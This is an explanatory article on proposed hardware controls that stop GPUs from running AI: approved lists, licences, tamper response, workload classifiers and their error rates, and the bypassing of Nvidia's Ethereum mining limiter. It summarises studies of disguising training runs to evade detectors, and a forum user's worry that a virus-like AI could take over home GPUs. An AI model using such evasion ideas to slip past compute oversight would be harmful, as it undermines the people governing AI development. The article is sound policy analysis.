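# GPUs designed to refuse AI workloads: verified sandboxes, approved lists, licences, remote-only computing and tamper response

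## What is meant by a GPU that refuses AI, and who has proposed one?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw video games, where millions of pixels each need a little arithmetic many times a second, and each can be calculated almost independently of the others. Scientists later used GPUs for weather models and protein simulations. GPUs now also run most artificial intelligence (AI), and some people want to block or control that use. Their proposals range from forum posts to circuit designs with a transistor count. The common idea is to put the limit in or around the chip, where the machine's owner cannot easily remove it.

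A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference uses the finished model to produce answers. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time in both. The basic step multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of weights W, computing each output as a sum of products: y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs about 16.8 million multiplications for each list of inputs. No output depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor with a few dozen cores would take far longer. Games use the same operation with four-by-four tables to rotate objects in a scene, which is one reason critics doubt that a chip can tell AI from other work.

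Training can need far more hardware than inference. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), training the most capable models takes more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. A small model can run on one gaming card. A rule that catches every large training run may therefore miss somebody running a downloaded model at home.

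### From program to silicon

A job passes through four layers, and most of the proposals put their check at one of them. The application, such as a game or a program for running AI models, sends its work to the driver. The driver is software from the GPU's maker that runs on the computer's main processor and turns general requests into commands for that particular chip. Firmware, which is low-level code on the GPU itself, starts the chip and manages things like its power and clock speed. The circuit, the lowest layer, multiplies and adds whatever numbers arrive.

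The owner of a GPU has less control over its driver than over applications, and least over its circuits. Anyone can change an application, and a competent programmer can patch a driver or go back to an old version, but changing a circuit after it has left the factory takes laboratory equipment.

Without secure boot, firmware would be nearly as easy to change as a driver. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed by its maker. The maker signs each release with a private key, and the device checks the signature and does not start if the check fails. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a proposal for licences enforced in firmware, cites Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Rollback protection blocks a return to older signed firmware with a known security flaw, and key revocation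 cancels a signing key that has leaked.

Part of the foundation for a GPU that refuses AI is already on sale, but secure boot only verifies who signed the firmware. It does not ensure that the firmware is free of mistakes or limit which models the GPU runs afterwards.

### The forum proposal of 2025

The plainest proposal to keep AI off GPUs altogether is in *Share AI Safety Ideas*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. A pseudonymous user called ank made the proposal. An earlier thread by ank with the same title has comments from 26 February 2025. The opening post of a companion thread, also with that title, on the related forum LessWrong puts the previous round a month earlier, so the GPU proposal dates from about the end of March 2025. The threads invited half-baked ideas, and the proposal is an informal sketch. It includes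 no circuit or code, and its only costing is some guesses about Nvidia's profits.

Ank worried less about the large AI companies than about hackers and hostile states, who, ank argued, will run unsafe models even if the companies make their own safe. Ank also argued that an AI program that spreads like a virus could take over the unprotected GPUs in people's homes. As a modest first remedy, ank proposed that makers send GPUs a blacklist of dangerous models as a firmware update, and move to an approved list if the dangerous models became too numerous to name.

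A longer follow-up went further and described GPUs that support no AI at all. Games and simulations would carry on roughly as they did in 2020, on chips with a "Mathematically Proven Secure GPU OS", meaning an operating system that comes with a proof of its security. Each GPU would be a sealed sandbox, would need an internet connection to work, and would destroy itself if someone tampered with it. (It would also call the FBI, a detail ank seems to have meant as a joke.)

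As a less drastic option, ank suggested GPUs that run AI models only if they are on an approved list, comparing this to Apple's App Store and Nintendo's control over games for its Switch console. A central server, perhaps under an international agency, would keep the list, and a GPU might stop working if it went more than a few days without an update.

Ank came to prefer a third version, in which GPUs would not be in private hands at all. International scientists would run them in a cloud and stream only the output to users. Ank's reason, which also counts against the other two versions, was that people had broken the software locks on the iPhone and the Switch almost at once, while Google Docs, a cloud service, had never suffered a major break-in as far as ank knew.

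"Sandbox" has two meanings in this discussion. In a no-AI GPU, the sandbox keeps AI out. The opening answer also describes a "non-agentic" GPU, which must be able to run a language model but confines it to the sandbox, letting only text or images through so that the model cannot act on the outside world by itself.

Another forum user agreed with the plan's direction on many points but replied that parts of it were not viable as described and that some of its claims were implausible or false. More specifically, the critic objected that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a model is safe, and that people have long got round blacklists of software and websites. Ank answered that antivirus programs also rely on imperfect lists and are still worth having. That seems a fair defence of a partial measure, but it doesn't support ank's claim that such GPUs would make the world "100% safe". The critic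 lost patience when ank offered a proof that a language model is safe because its file is static. A file of weights does nothing until a processor runs it, but that doesn't prove it is safe, since the same is true of a computer virus.

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety at the Level of GPUs*, a forum post that refers to events of mid-2026, revives the idea in a narrower form. It is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. A GPU would load a model only if the model came with a safety certificate, much as a browser expects a certificate from a website. The check would go into CUDA, the Nvidia software through which most AI programs reach the chip, so it would run at the driver level, where an owner has a good deal of control. The post concedes that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and suggests instead certifying that the weights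 are the developer's unaltered originals. This requirement might apply only to the most powerful models, because a general rule would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running their own harmless variants.

### Engineering work with overlapping aims

Hardware researchers have been working on neighbouring problems, though none of the designs below sets out to ban AI.

The proposal closest to the forum idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, described the aim as a chip that checks computations against rules several governments could set and update. Nobody would be able to bypass the chip's checks without permanently disabling it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed this into a design with a tamper-proof enclosure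 around the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip and can enforce the rules.

The memo rated the parts between 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use, and judged that a concentrated effort could produce prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible, but listed several unsolved technical problems and warned that early versions might have to compromise on security.

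Other designs are smaller. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed putting thousands of tiny circuits inside each AI chip, each of which blocks essential operations unless it has received an up-to-date authorisation. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton University designed controls that reduce the hardware resources available to AI while the chip is running. They report that cutting a resource to one eighth reduces performance by up to 80 per cent.

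These designs also cover far fewer chips than ank had in mind. Ank wanted to replace every GPU, including home gaming cards, while the engineers focus mostly on the expensive processors in data centres. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these processors made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. They see the small share as an advantage, because rules for so few chips would barely affect the rest of computing. Petrie and colleagues list as a limitation that flexHEGs could govern only the most capable ("frontier") AI systems.

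I would not expect the boundary to hold by itself.

 

O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in large numbers and connected them for AI training, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service. Gaming cards can be cheaper than data-centre chips, and some are not covered by export controls.

### Three goals that people run together

"A GPU that refuses AI" can mean a GPU that refuses all AI, one that refuses unapproved AI, or one that refuses all work unless it holds a licence (a signed, expiring message that lets the chip keep working). Each type of check requires a different amount of information about the job.

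Refusing all AI is the most demanding option because the check has to recognise AI in any program, even if its author has disguised it. The check must also avoid mistaking other work, such as a fluid simulation, for a neural network.

A GPU can block unapproved AI in two ways. It can check whether a job is AI and, if so, which model it is, or it can reject every program that is not on the approved list. The second method needs no AI detector, but somebody has to approve every game and every piece of scientific software as well.

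A plain licence check is the simplest of the three to build, because it needs only a valid signature and a date or usage count, with no information about the job. It is also the least selective, since a licensed chip will run any model and a chip with an expired licence will not even render a game. Petrie and colleagues describe a mixed version in which only computations above some size need a licence. This exempts small users, but the chip must then measure the size of a job reliably, even when someone has split it into pieces.

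| Mechanism | Where the check sits | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Verified GPU operating system | System software and firmware on the GPU | Refuse all AI |
| Throttling | Circuit | A weaker form of refusing all AI: it runs, but slowly |
| Approved list | Firmware | Refuse unapproved AI |
| Safety certificate for each model | Driver | Refuse unapproved AI |
| Guarantee processor | Separate processor beside the AI chip | Refuse unapproved AI; can also demand a licence |
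| Offline licence | Firmware | Refuse everything without a licence |
| Embedded off-switch | Circuit | Refuse everything without a licence |
| Remote-only GPUs | Data centre | Any of the three, depending on the operator's rules |
| Tamper response | Enclosure around the chip | None alone; it protects the other mechanisms |

Ank's no-AI GPU mixes two of these goals. Its operating system is meant to keep AI out, but requiring a permanent internet connection belongs to a licence scheme and would stop a game during a network failure.

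### Three levels of adversary

Whether a mechanism works depends on who is trying to defeat it. The lowest level of attacker is a hobbyist who can install a modified driver, load old firmware or alter a model file, but who has no laboratory. Once one expert publishes a working method, thousands of hobbyists can copy it the same evening, so a lock meant for hobbyists has to withstand the best software attacker who takes an interest in it.

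A well-funded company or criminal group can hire hardware engineers to open the casing and read the signals between components, and it can afford to ruin a few dozen GPUs while learning how. It can also buy through front companies or bribe an insider. Some of its options need no tools. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes an owner who saves up licences and uses them after the authority stops issuing new ones. The paper suggests that regulators require attestation, a signed statement by the chip, showing that the owner has used the old licences before they allocate more.

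The most capable attacker is a state with a chip laboratory. Its technicians can strip the packaging from a chip, photograph the circuit layer by layer under an electron microscope, and cut or rejoin individual wires with a beam of ions. The state may also be able to pressure the manufacturer. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors". Petrie and colleagues need that standard because they want rival governments to trust the same device.

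Whether an attack has to be repeated on every chip matters even to a state. If altering a GPU with an ion beam took one day, one machine would need about 270 years to alter the 100,000 GPUs of a large training cluster. But the state's spies would need to steal the private key that signs firmware for all of those GPUs only once, at least until the maker revoked the key.

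## Can a chip tell AI from other work?

The critic's most technical objection in the forum thread was that nobody can know what a given matrix multiplication is for, because AI and other programs use the same operation. Ank replied that each GPU would become an isolated unit with a safe model inside it, which doesn't answer the objection.

A small example shows that the critic was right about the single operation. Take a table W with 0.6 and −0.8 in its first row and 0.8 and 0.6 in its second, and multiply it by the list (10, 5):

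y₁ = 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 2

y₂ = 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11

In a game, (10, 5) could be the corner of a crate, ten metres east and five metres north of the point it turns around. W rotates the crate by about 53 degrees, which moves the corner to (2, 11). In a neural network, 10 and 5 could be the number of links and exclamation marks in an email. Each row of W would hold the weights of one artificial neuron, and the next layer would use the outputs, 2 and 11, to help classify the email as spam or not. In both cases, the circuit receives the same six numbers and returns the same two.

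After multiplying, a neural network usually applies another operation, often replacing negative outputs with zero. Games do the same when they light a surface. The game multiplies the direction the surface faces by the direction of the lamp. A negative result means the lamp is behind the surface, so the game sets it to zero.

Table size seems a more promising signal, but it is hard to check reliably. Games mostly use four-by-four tables, while language models use tables thousands of numbers wide. A GPU cuts large tables into small tiles and multiplies those, so the multiplying circuit never holds the whole table. The driver often receives the full dimensions, but an owner can patch it, and a check deeper in the hardware has less information about the job.

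### What a whole job gives away

A job contains billions of multiplications, and their pattern over time can vary with the type of work. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues listed several observable properties that they thought could probably distinguish AI from graphics and scientific computing.

One signal is the type of arithmetic a program uses. AI programs spend much of their time on multiply-accumulate instructions, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. They also tend to use less precise numbers than scientific programs do. Heim and colleagues expected precision to separate AI from most scientific computing, but only "possibly" from gaming.

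Memory traffic is another possible sign of AI work. A chip running a language model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, has to read about 16 gigabytes from memory for every word or part of a word it generates for a single user. Large training runs also send a lot of data between chips, in patterns that depend on how the developers have divided the model. A home GPU running a small model doesn't produce this traffic between chips.

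Power draw and duration are the easiest signals to measure. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Few other jobs use that much power for that long. But a chatbot answering one question on a gaming card may finish in seconds, and power draw alone would not distinguish a long training run from a climate simulation.

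No single signal is enough to tell what kind of job a chip is running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested one popular measure, the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic, on an H100. Of 286 set-ups that were not training, nearly all of them ordinary inference, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Researchers therefore combine signals in a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort jobs.

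### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

Policy papers repeatedly cite a figure of 95 per cent for how accurately classifiers can identify AI training. Ansari's survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster, reached this accuracy across ten model architectures. Ansari rates the method as deployable today where users cooperate.

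The original research, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), tested whether classifiers could tell neural networks apart, not whether they could tell AI from other work. The researchers ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 GPUs, all of them neural networks, from ten families with 26 variants between them. They logged seven readings from each GPU, such as power, temperature and memory use, and used classifiers to identify the variant from about a minute of readings. The best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time.

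*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised this to just over 95 per cent on the same collection by summarising each run from beginning to end.

So the 95 per cent is a score for telling neural networks apart from one another. The collection contained no games, weather models or other non-AI jobs that a classifier could have mistaken for AI. Others described the result more loosely when they cited it. Heim and colleagues wrote of "distinguishing AI workloads", and Ansari, citing them, wrote of identifying AI training.

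A GPU that refuses AI work would also have to recognise it early in a run, and the MIT results are discouraging. Weiss and colleagues used readings from the whole run, so their method would identify the work too late to refuse it. When Tang and colleagues gave their best classifier only the first minute of readings, its accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the network.

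The 95 per cent score may overstate even how well the classifier tells networks apart. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU recordings, because many jobs ran on several GPUs at once. Weiss and colleagues describe no step to keep recordings of the same job out of both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have been trained on near-copies of its test cases. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that real users would be more varied.

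### Newer tests that include other work

Two studies from 2026 address the question more directly. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200 data-centre chip. They read nine built-in counters once a second and trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to classify whether half a minute of readings came from training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time.

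Rahman and Tajdari's 185 non-AI runs included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering and idle GPUs. But their main score measures how well the system distinguishes training from everything else, so a chatbot answering questions counts as "not training". A GPU meant to refuse all AI would have to detect that chatbot too. The system has a stage that separates AI from other work, but they don't report a score for that stage alone.

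In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured how accurately a classifier could tell AI from other work. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI with 97 per cent accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they cut the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original, so the method doesn't need especially fast measurements.

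This comes closest to testing a no-AI GPU, but the non-AI workloads were easy cases: an idle GPU and 24 small programs that each repeat one operation, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices. A game, by contrast, mixes many operations and changes with each move the player makes. The inference jobs were also simplified, since the models processed blocks of text but did not write any.

| Study | What the classifier had to decide | Non-AI jobs in the data | Accuracy |
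|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Which neural network is running | None | Just over 95% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or anything else | Science, mining, rendering, idle GPUs | 98.2% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI | Idle GPU and single-operation tests | 97% |

Both 2026 studies probably also make a no-AI GPU look more effective than it would be, because training is easier to recognise than inference. Training has an extra backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as much calculation as producing the output. Training then updates the weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step shows up as a brief dip in power. Inference has neither step and is just a series of matrix multiplications with a few simple functions in between, which is the case the critic had in mind.

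### Users who disguise their work

The scores above are mostly for jobs that nobody had tried to disguise, but buyers who want to run AI on a GPU that refuses it will try to disguise their work. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining gave miners the same incentive. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed classification that withstands such attempts as an unsolved problem. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether classification withstands them.

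The two studies published later that year began to address this. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise for training jobs, retraining the classifier after each round. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every case. To simulate an opponent with a new disguise, they also left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data. The classifier then caught 92.2 per cent of cases from the omitted family on average, but only 42.6 per cent for the hardest family.

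Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training runs. For each disguise, they trained their classifier on examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of training runs for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional rule raised the fourth to 98 per cent or more, but they designed that rule already knowing the disguise. I think the earlier 48 to 88 per cent is a better guide to how well the classifier would detect a new one.

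Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier, trained only on undisguised jobs, completely missed one of the early disguises. A detector fixed in silicon at the factory would have the same weakness for the life of the GPU, because it could not be retrained on new disguises. A detector in firmware could be retrained, but someone would have to keep collecting new disguises and sending out updates for as long as people use the cards.

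In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, a serious loss for a company training a large model. A hobbyist, though, might not mind a chatbot that writes at half speed. Neither study tested inference disguised as a game, so the detection rate and the slowdown are unknown for the case that matters most for a no-AI GPU at home.

The owner could also forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the counters cannot be forged, which current GPUs do not guarantee. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers the worst case, in which the owner may have modified both the computer and the GPU's firmware and no reported reading is trustworthy. An external probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's does not rely on the counters, but an inspector needs physical access to the machine, probably all the time. Such access is conceivable in a data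 centre, where the operator can also check network traffic and billing records, but it is not feasible for GPUs in a million private homes.

### When AI jobs are rare

When few jobs are AI, most of the jobs a detector flags can be non-AI, even if the detector is 95 per cent accurate. Suppose people run 1,000,000 jobs, 1 per cent of them AI, and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both AI and non-AI jobs. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 AI jobs and 49,500 of the 990,000 others, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged jobs are AI. A GPU that refused every flagged job would block about five non-AI jobs for each AI job it blocked.

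Rahman and Tajdari's detector does better, but not by enough. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other runs. If 1 per cent of jobs were training and those rates held, about 25 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In the study, 97 per cent of alarms were correct because most of the runs were training.

If 1 per cent of jobs are AI and a detector catches 95 per cent of them, nine out of ten alarms will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 940 ordinary jobs. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more AI through.

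Continuous checking makes false alarms a bigger problem. A two-hour gaming session contains 240 half-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent the GPU would interrupt it about seven times on average. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster in certain games, which would be unplayable while others ran without trouble.

False alarms are much less of a problem in data centres. If half of the jobs were AI, 95 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be correct. A cloud company can also ask the customer about a suspicious job before acting, and Heim and colleagues recommend this when the classifier's result is uncertain. They still warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes keeping false positives rare among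 the design goals for its guarantee processor.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In general, a GPU could not read a program before running it and determine for certain what it will do. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

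The proof shows that such a checker would solve a problem known to have no solution. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program gives the same answers as chatbot X. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like chatbot X. The new program gives the chatbot's answers if P finishes, and never answers if P runs for ever, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

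The theorem doesn't settle whether a chip can tell AI from other work, because it only covers a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A classifier could still be right 97 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, while a GPU has a fixed amount of memory and can stop a job after an hour. A detector that watches a job as it runs doesn't have to predict what the job will do.

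An approved list avoids the theorem. The GPU calculates a fingerprint of the submitted file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the fingerprints on the list. The GPU doesn't need to analyse the program, because somebody has already decided whether to approve it. A designer could also make users declare their computations in a form that the hardware can check, or have the GPU refuse every program that comes without a proof that it is harmless. Requiring a proof would also block many harmless programs because nobody had managed to write one for them.

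### Neural networks inside graphics

It is also unclear what should count as AI, most of all in graphics.

Researchers were running neural networks on graphics cards before the cards officially supported general calculations. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung described a network that found text in images in *GPU Implementation of Neural Networks* (2004). Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard also trained a small network on the card in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005). Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for general calculations on graphics cards, in 2007.

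The programmer presented the network as a picture, storing its inputs and weights as textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects. Each number became the colour of a pixel. A shader, a small program that normally calculates how a pixel should look, multiplied the colours and added the results. The card then wrote the answer to an image that never appeared on a screen. Oh and Jung reported a 20-fold speed-up on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card from 2002.

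Removing CUDA from a GPU would therefore not stop it from running AI. AI can also run through the graphics functions, though less conveniently, and a GPU without those functions can't run games.

Games now contain neural networks. Nvidia introduced Deep Learning Super Sampling (DLSS) in 2018. The game draws each frame at a low resolution to save time, and a neural network on the same GPU fills in the missing detail. Later versions also generate whole frames between the ones the game has drawn. The 2025 version uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Ank wanted games to carry on roughly as they were in 2020, but DLSS already existed by then.

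Scientific computing is also hard to separate from AI. *Minos* (2026), a study of how GPU jobs use power and hardware, puts some of its test programs in a mixed category of scientific computing and machine learning. One of them, DeePMD, uses deep learning to simulate how molecules move. Whoever writes the rules for a no-AI GPU must decide whether it should run DeePMD, and a more accurate classifier would not help them decide.

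Forbidding DLSS would make many games run more slowly or look worse. To allow it, the GPU would have to keep the circuits that make neural networks fast, and it would need a way to run the DLSS network while blocking a chatbot built from the same basic operations. The obvious way is for Nvidia to sign its network and for the GPU to reject unsigned ones, but the GPU would then be enforcing an approved list instead of blocking all AI.

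## What happened when Nvidia limited single uses of its graphics cards?

In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. Miners had good financial reasons to want the lost speed back. Their contest with Nvidia is the closest thing yet to a field test of a GPU that refuses AI workloads.

Until September 2022, computers on the Ethereum network competed to add each new batch of transactions to a shared record, and the winner received new coins. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes the calculation. The GPU combines data about the batch with a trial number and uses the result to pick an entry from a table of about 4 gigabytes in its memory. It mixes that entry into the result, then repeats the picking and mixing 64 times. The final number wins only if it is no higher than a set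 threshold, so the GPU usually has to try again with another trial number. Miners measure their speed, the hash rate, in millions of trials a second (MH/s).

Gaming cards suit cryptocurrency mining because their memory is fast. Smith (2021) estimated in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that an RTX 3060 mining at full speed would make a profit of around $5 a day. At that rate, a card bought at its list price of $329 would have paid for itself in about 66 days. Miners were buying up cards already in short supply, and gamers struggled to find any.

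### The limiter of February 2021

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent. The announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, did not name the attributes.

Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining cards, the CMP, which had no display outputs. Xing gives Nvidia's cryptocurrency revenue for the four quarters of its 2022 financial year as $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million, so many miners did buy CMP cards.

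Nvidia first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then gave a fuller statement, which appears in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware. The handshake relied on signature checks, so that a card would reject a driver or firmware that its owner had altered.

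In mid-March, reports spread that miners had beaten the limiter. Some of these reports were wrong, because the miners were mining a different coin, Ravencoin, which the limiter apparently didn't restrict (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*).

The next report was true. Nvidia itself had released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and to people who try out early versions of Windows. The driver did not contain the complete limiter, so some owners could mine at full speed. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed it from its website less than a month after the card's launch.

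The signature checks had worked as designed, and the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Secure boot has the same weakness. Smith pointed out that the driver had no expiry date and that people would keep sharing copies, so owners of existing cards could use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

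### Repairs and further losses

Nvidia could not repair the cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. RTX 3060s that left the factory from mid-May 2021 needed driver 466.27 or later. Despite its lower number, 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown one or two eFuses in each new chip. An eFuse is a link that the maker can permanently break, and a broken one could make the chip reject old firmware. The new firmware would then reject old drivers.

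The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reported that on 18 May Nvidia extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Nvidia said in Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people already owned would keep their full speed. The two most expensive cards of that generation, the RTX 3090 and the later RTX 3090 Ti, never had a limiter.

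Miners then recovered the lost speed in stages. Cibean reports in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that an RTX 3080 Ti reached about 80 MH/s before May 2022, roughly 70 per cent of its full speed. That month the mining-software company NiceHash released a program that took the same card above 110 MH/s and restored full speed on most limited cards. The program worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm. A tool that had promised to restore full speed a couple of months earlier turned out to be malware.

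A revised limiter on two newer cards lasted slightly longer. NiceHash soon raised the cards from about 50 to 90 per cent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

| Limiter | Main cards | On sale from | Mining speed after the 2022 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | RTX 3060 | February 2021 | 100% |
| Second version | New RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080; all RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | Mid-2021 | 100% |
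| Third version | RTX 3050, RTX 3080 12GB | 2022 | About 90% |

All three versions of the limiter eventually failed, but the delay still helped Nvidia. Leaving aside the faulty driver, miners waited about 15 months for full speed. By then most cards needed close to a year of mining to earn back their price, and four months later Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. It is harder to judge whether the limiter got more cards to gamers, because supply, card prices and the value of Ethereum were all changing at once.

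### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia's next well-known restriction was aimed at AI. US export rules give each chip a performance score and restrict sales to China of chips that score 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value the chip handles. Nvidia had met the limit with an earlier card for China, the RTX 4090D, by switching on fewer of the chip's processing cores. The RTX 5090D has the same number of cores and the same clock speeds as the ordinary RTX 5090. Only its rated AI performance is lower, by 29 per cent, at 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352.

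The new rating closely fits the export rule. Nvidia's advertised figures are for four-bit values and assume the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. The export score doesn't count skipped work. The ordinary card therefore scores 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704, and the 5090D scores 4,750.

How Nvidia enforces the lower figure is unclear. Before the card went on sale, a user called Omonob on the Chinese forum Chiphell described a lock that takes effect after three seconds of certain kinds of work. Foreign news sites relied on machine translations of the post and reported it differently. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* says the lock responds to AI tasks, mining and the use of several GPUs together. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* mentions AI inference and mining but adds that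 generative AI is apparently not affected, which is confusing because a chatbot performs inference when it writes an answer. According to the translation in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance*, the forum user was unsure whether the limits were specific to the 5090D.

Independent tests since the 5090D went on sale on 30 January 2025 suggest that the restriction doesn't slow games. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* reports that an unmodified 5090D did about as well as the ordinary card in graphics tests (26,398 points against 26,234 in one benchmark). The overclocker also ran the card far above its normal speed, which contradicts the forum user's claim that nobody could overclock it, although he had to modify the circuit board and cool the card with liquid nitrogen.

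There is less evidence on AI performance. The review site Expreview ran AI benchmarks on the 5090D and its successor, the 5090 D V2, which has less memory. Wccftech reported that the V2 was up to 10 per cent slower in these tests. The tests show that the 5090D can run AI programs, but not how far either restricted card falls behind an ordinary 5090. No published test appears to have compared the 5090D with the 5090 on AI work or timed the three-second lock, which is still one person's claim. The 29 per cent difference is between Nvidia's own ratings, and buyers may not see it in practice.

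### Why AI is a harder target than Ethereum

Every Ethereum miner had to run the same calculation, because changing one step would give a wrong answer that the network would reject. Nvidia's engineers could therefore study that one algorithm and build a detector for it. AI users can choose among thousands of models, and they can alter the calculation because a slightly different answer is usually just as useful to them. A detector for AI would have to cover all of those models and future ones. Nvidia's first limiter did not even cover all mining, as the Ravencoin reports showed.

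Smith noted that Nvidia's driver checked not only the calculation but also how the card was connected, including whether it had a monitor, because mining rigs tend to be racks of cards without screens. Somebody running a chatbot at home probably has an ordinary computer with a monitor, so similar checks would not detect the chatbot.

Blocking games by mistake was also less of a worry with the mining limiter than it would be with an AI limiter, because games run neural networks such as DLSS but do not mine Ethereum. Nvidia's announcement of the mining limiter listed DLSS among the features that made the card good for gamers.

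Nvidia also did not try to block mining altogether. Halving the mining speed was enough for its purpose, because a miner's income depends directly on the hash rate. AI users can often put up with a slower card if it is cheap. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small language model on RTX 5090s, even though Nvidia limits the card's matrix circuits to half speed in one mode of calculation. The researchers could rent the card for $0.31 an hour, compared with $1.89 for the RTX PRO 6000, a professional model. Even at half speed, the RTX 5090 offered about two and a half times as much peak computing power per dollar.

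### What might make AI easier to restrict

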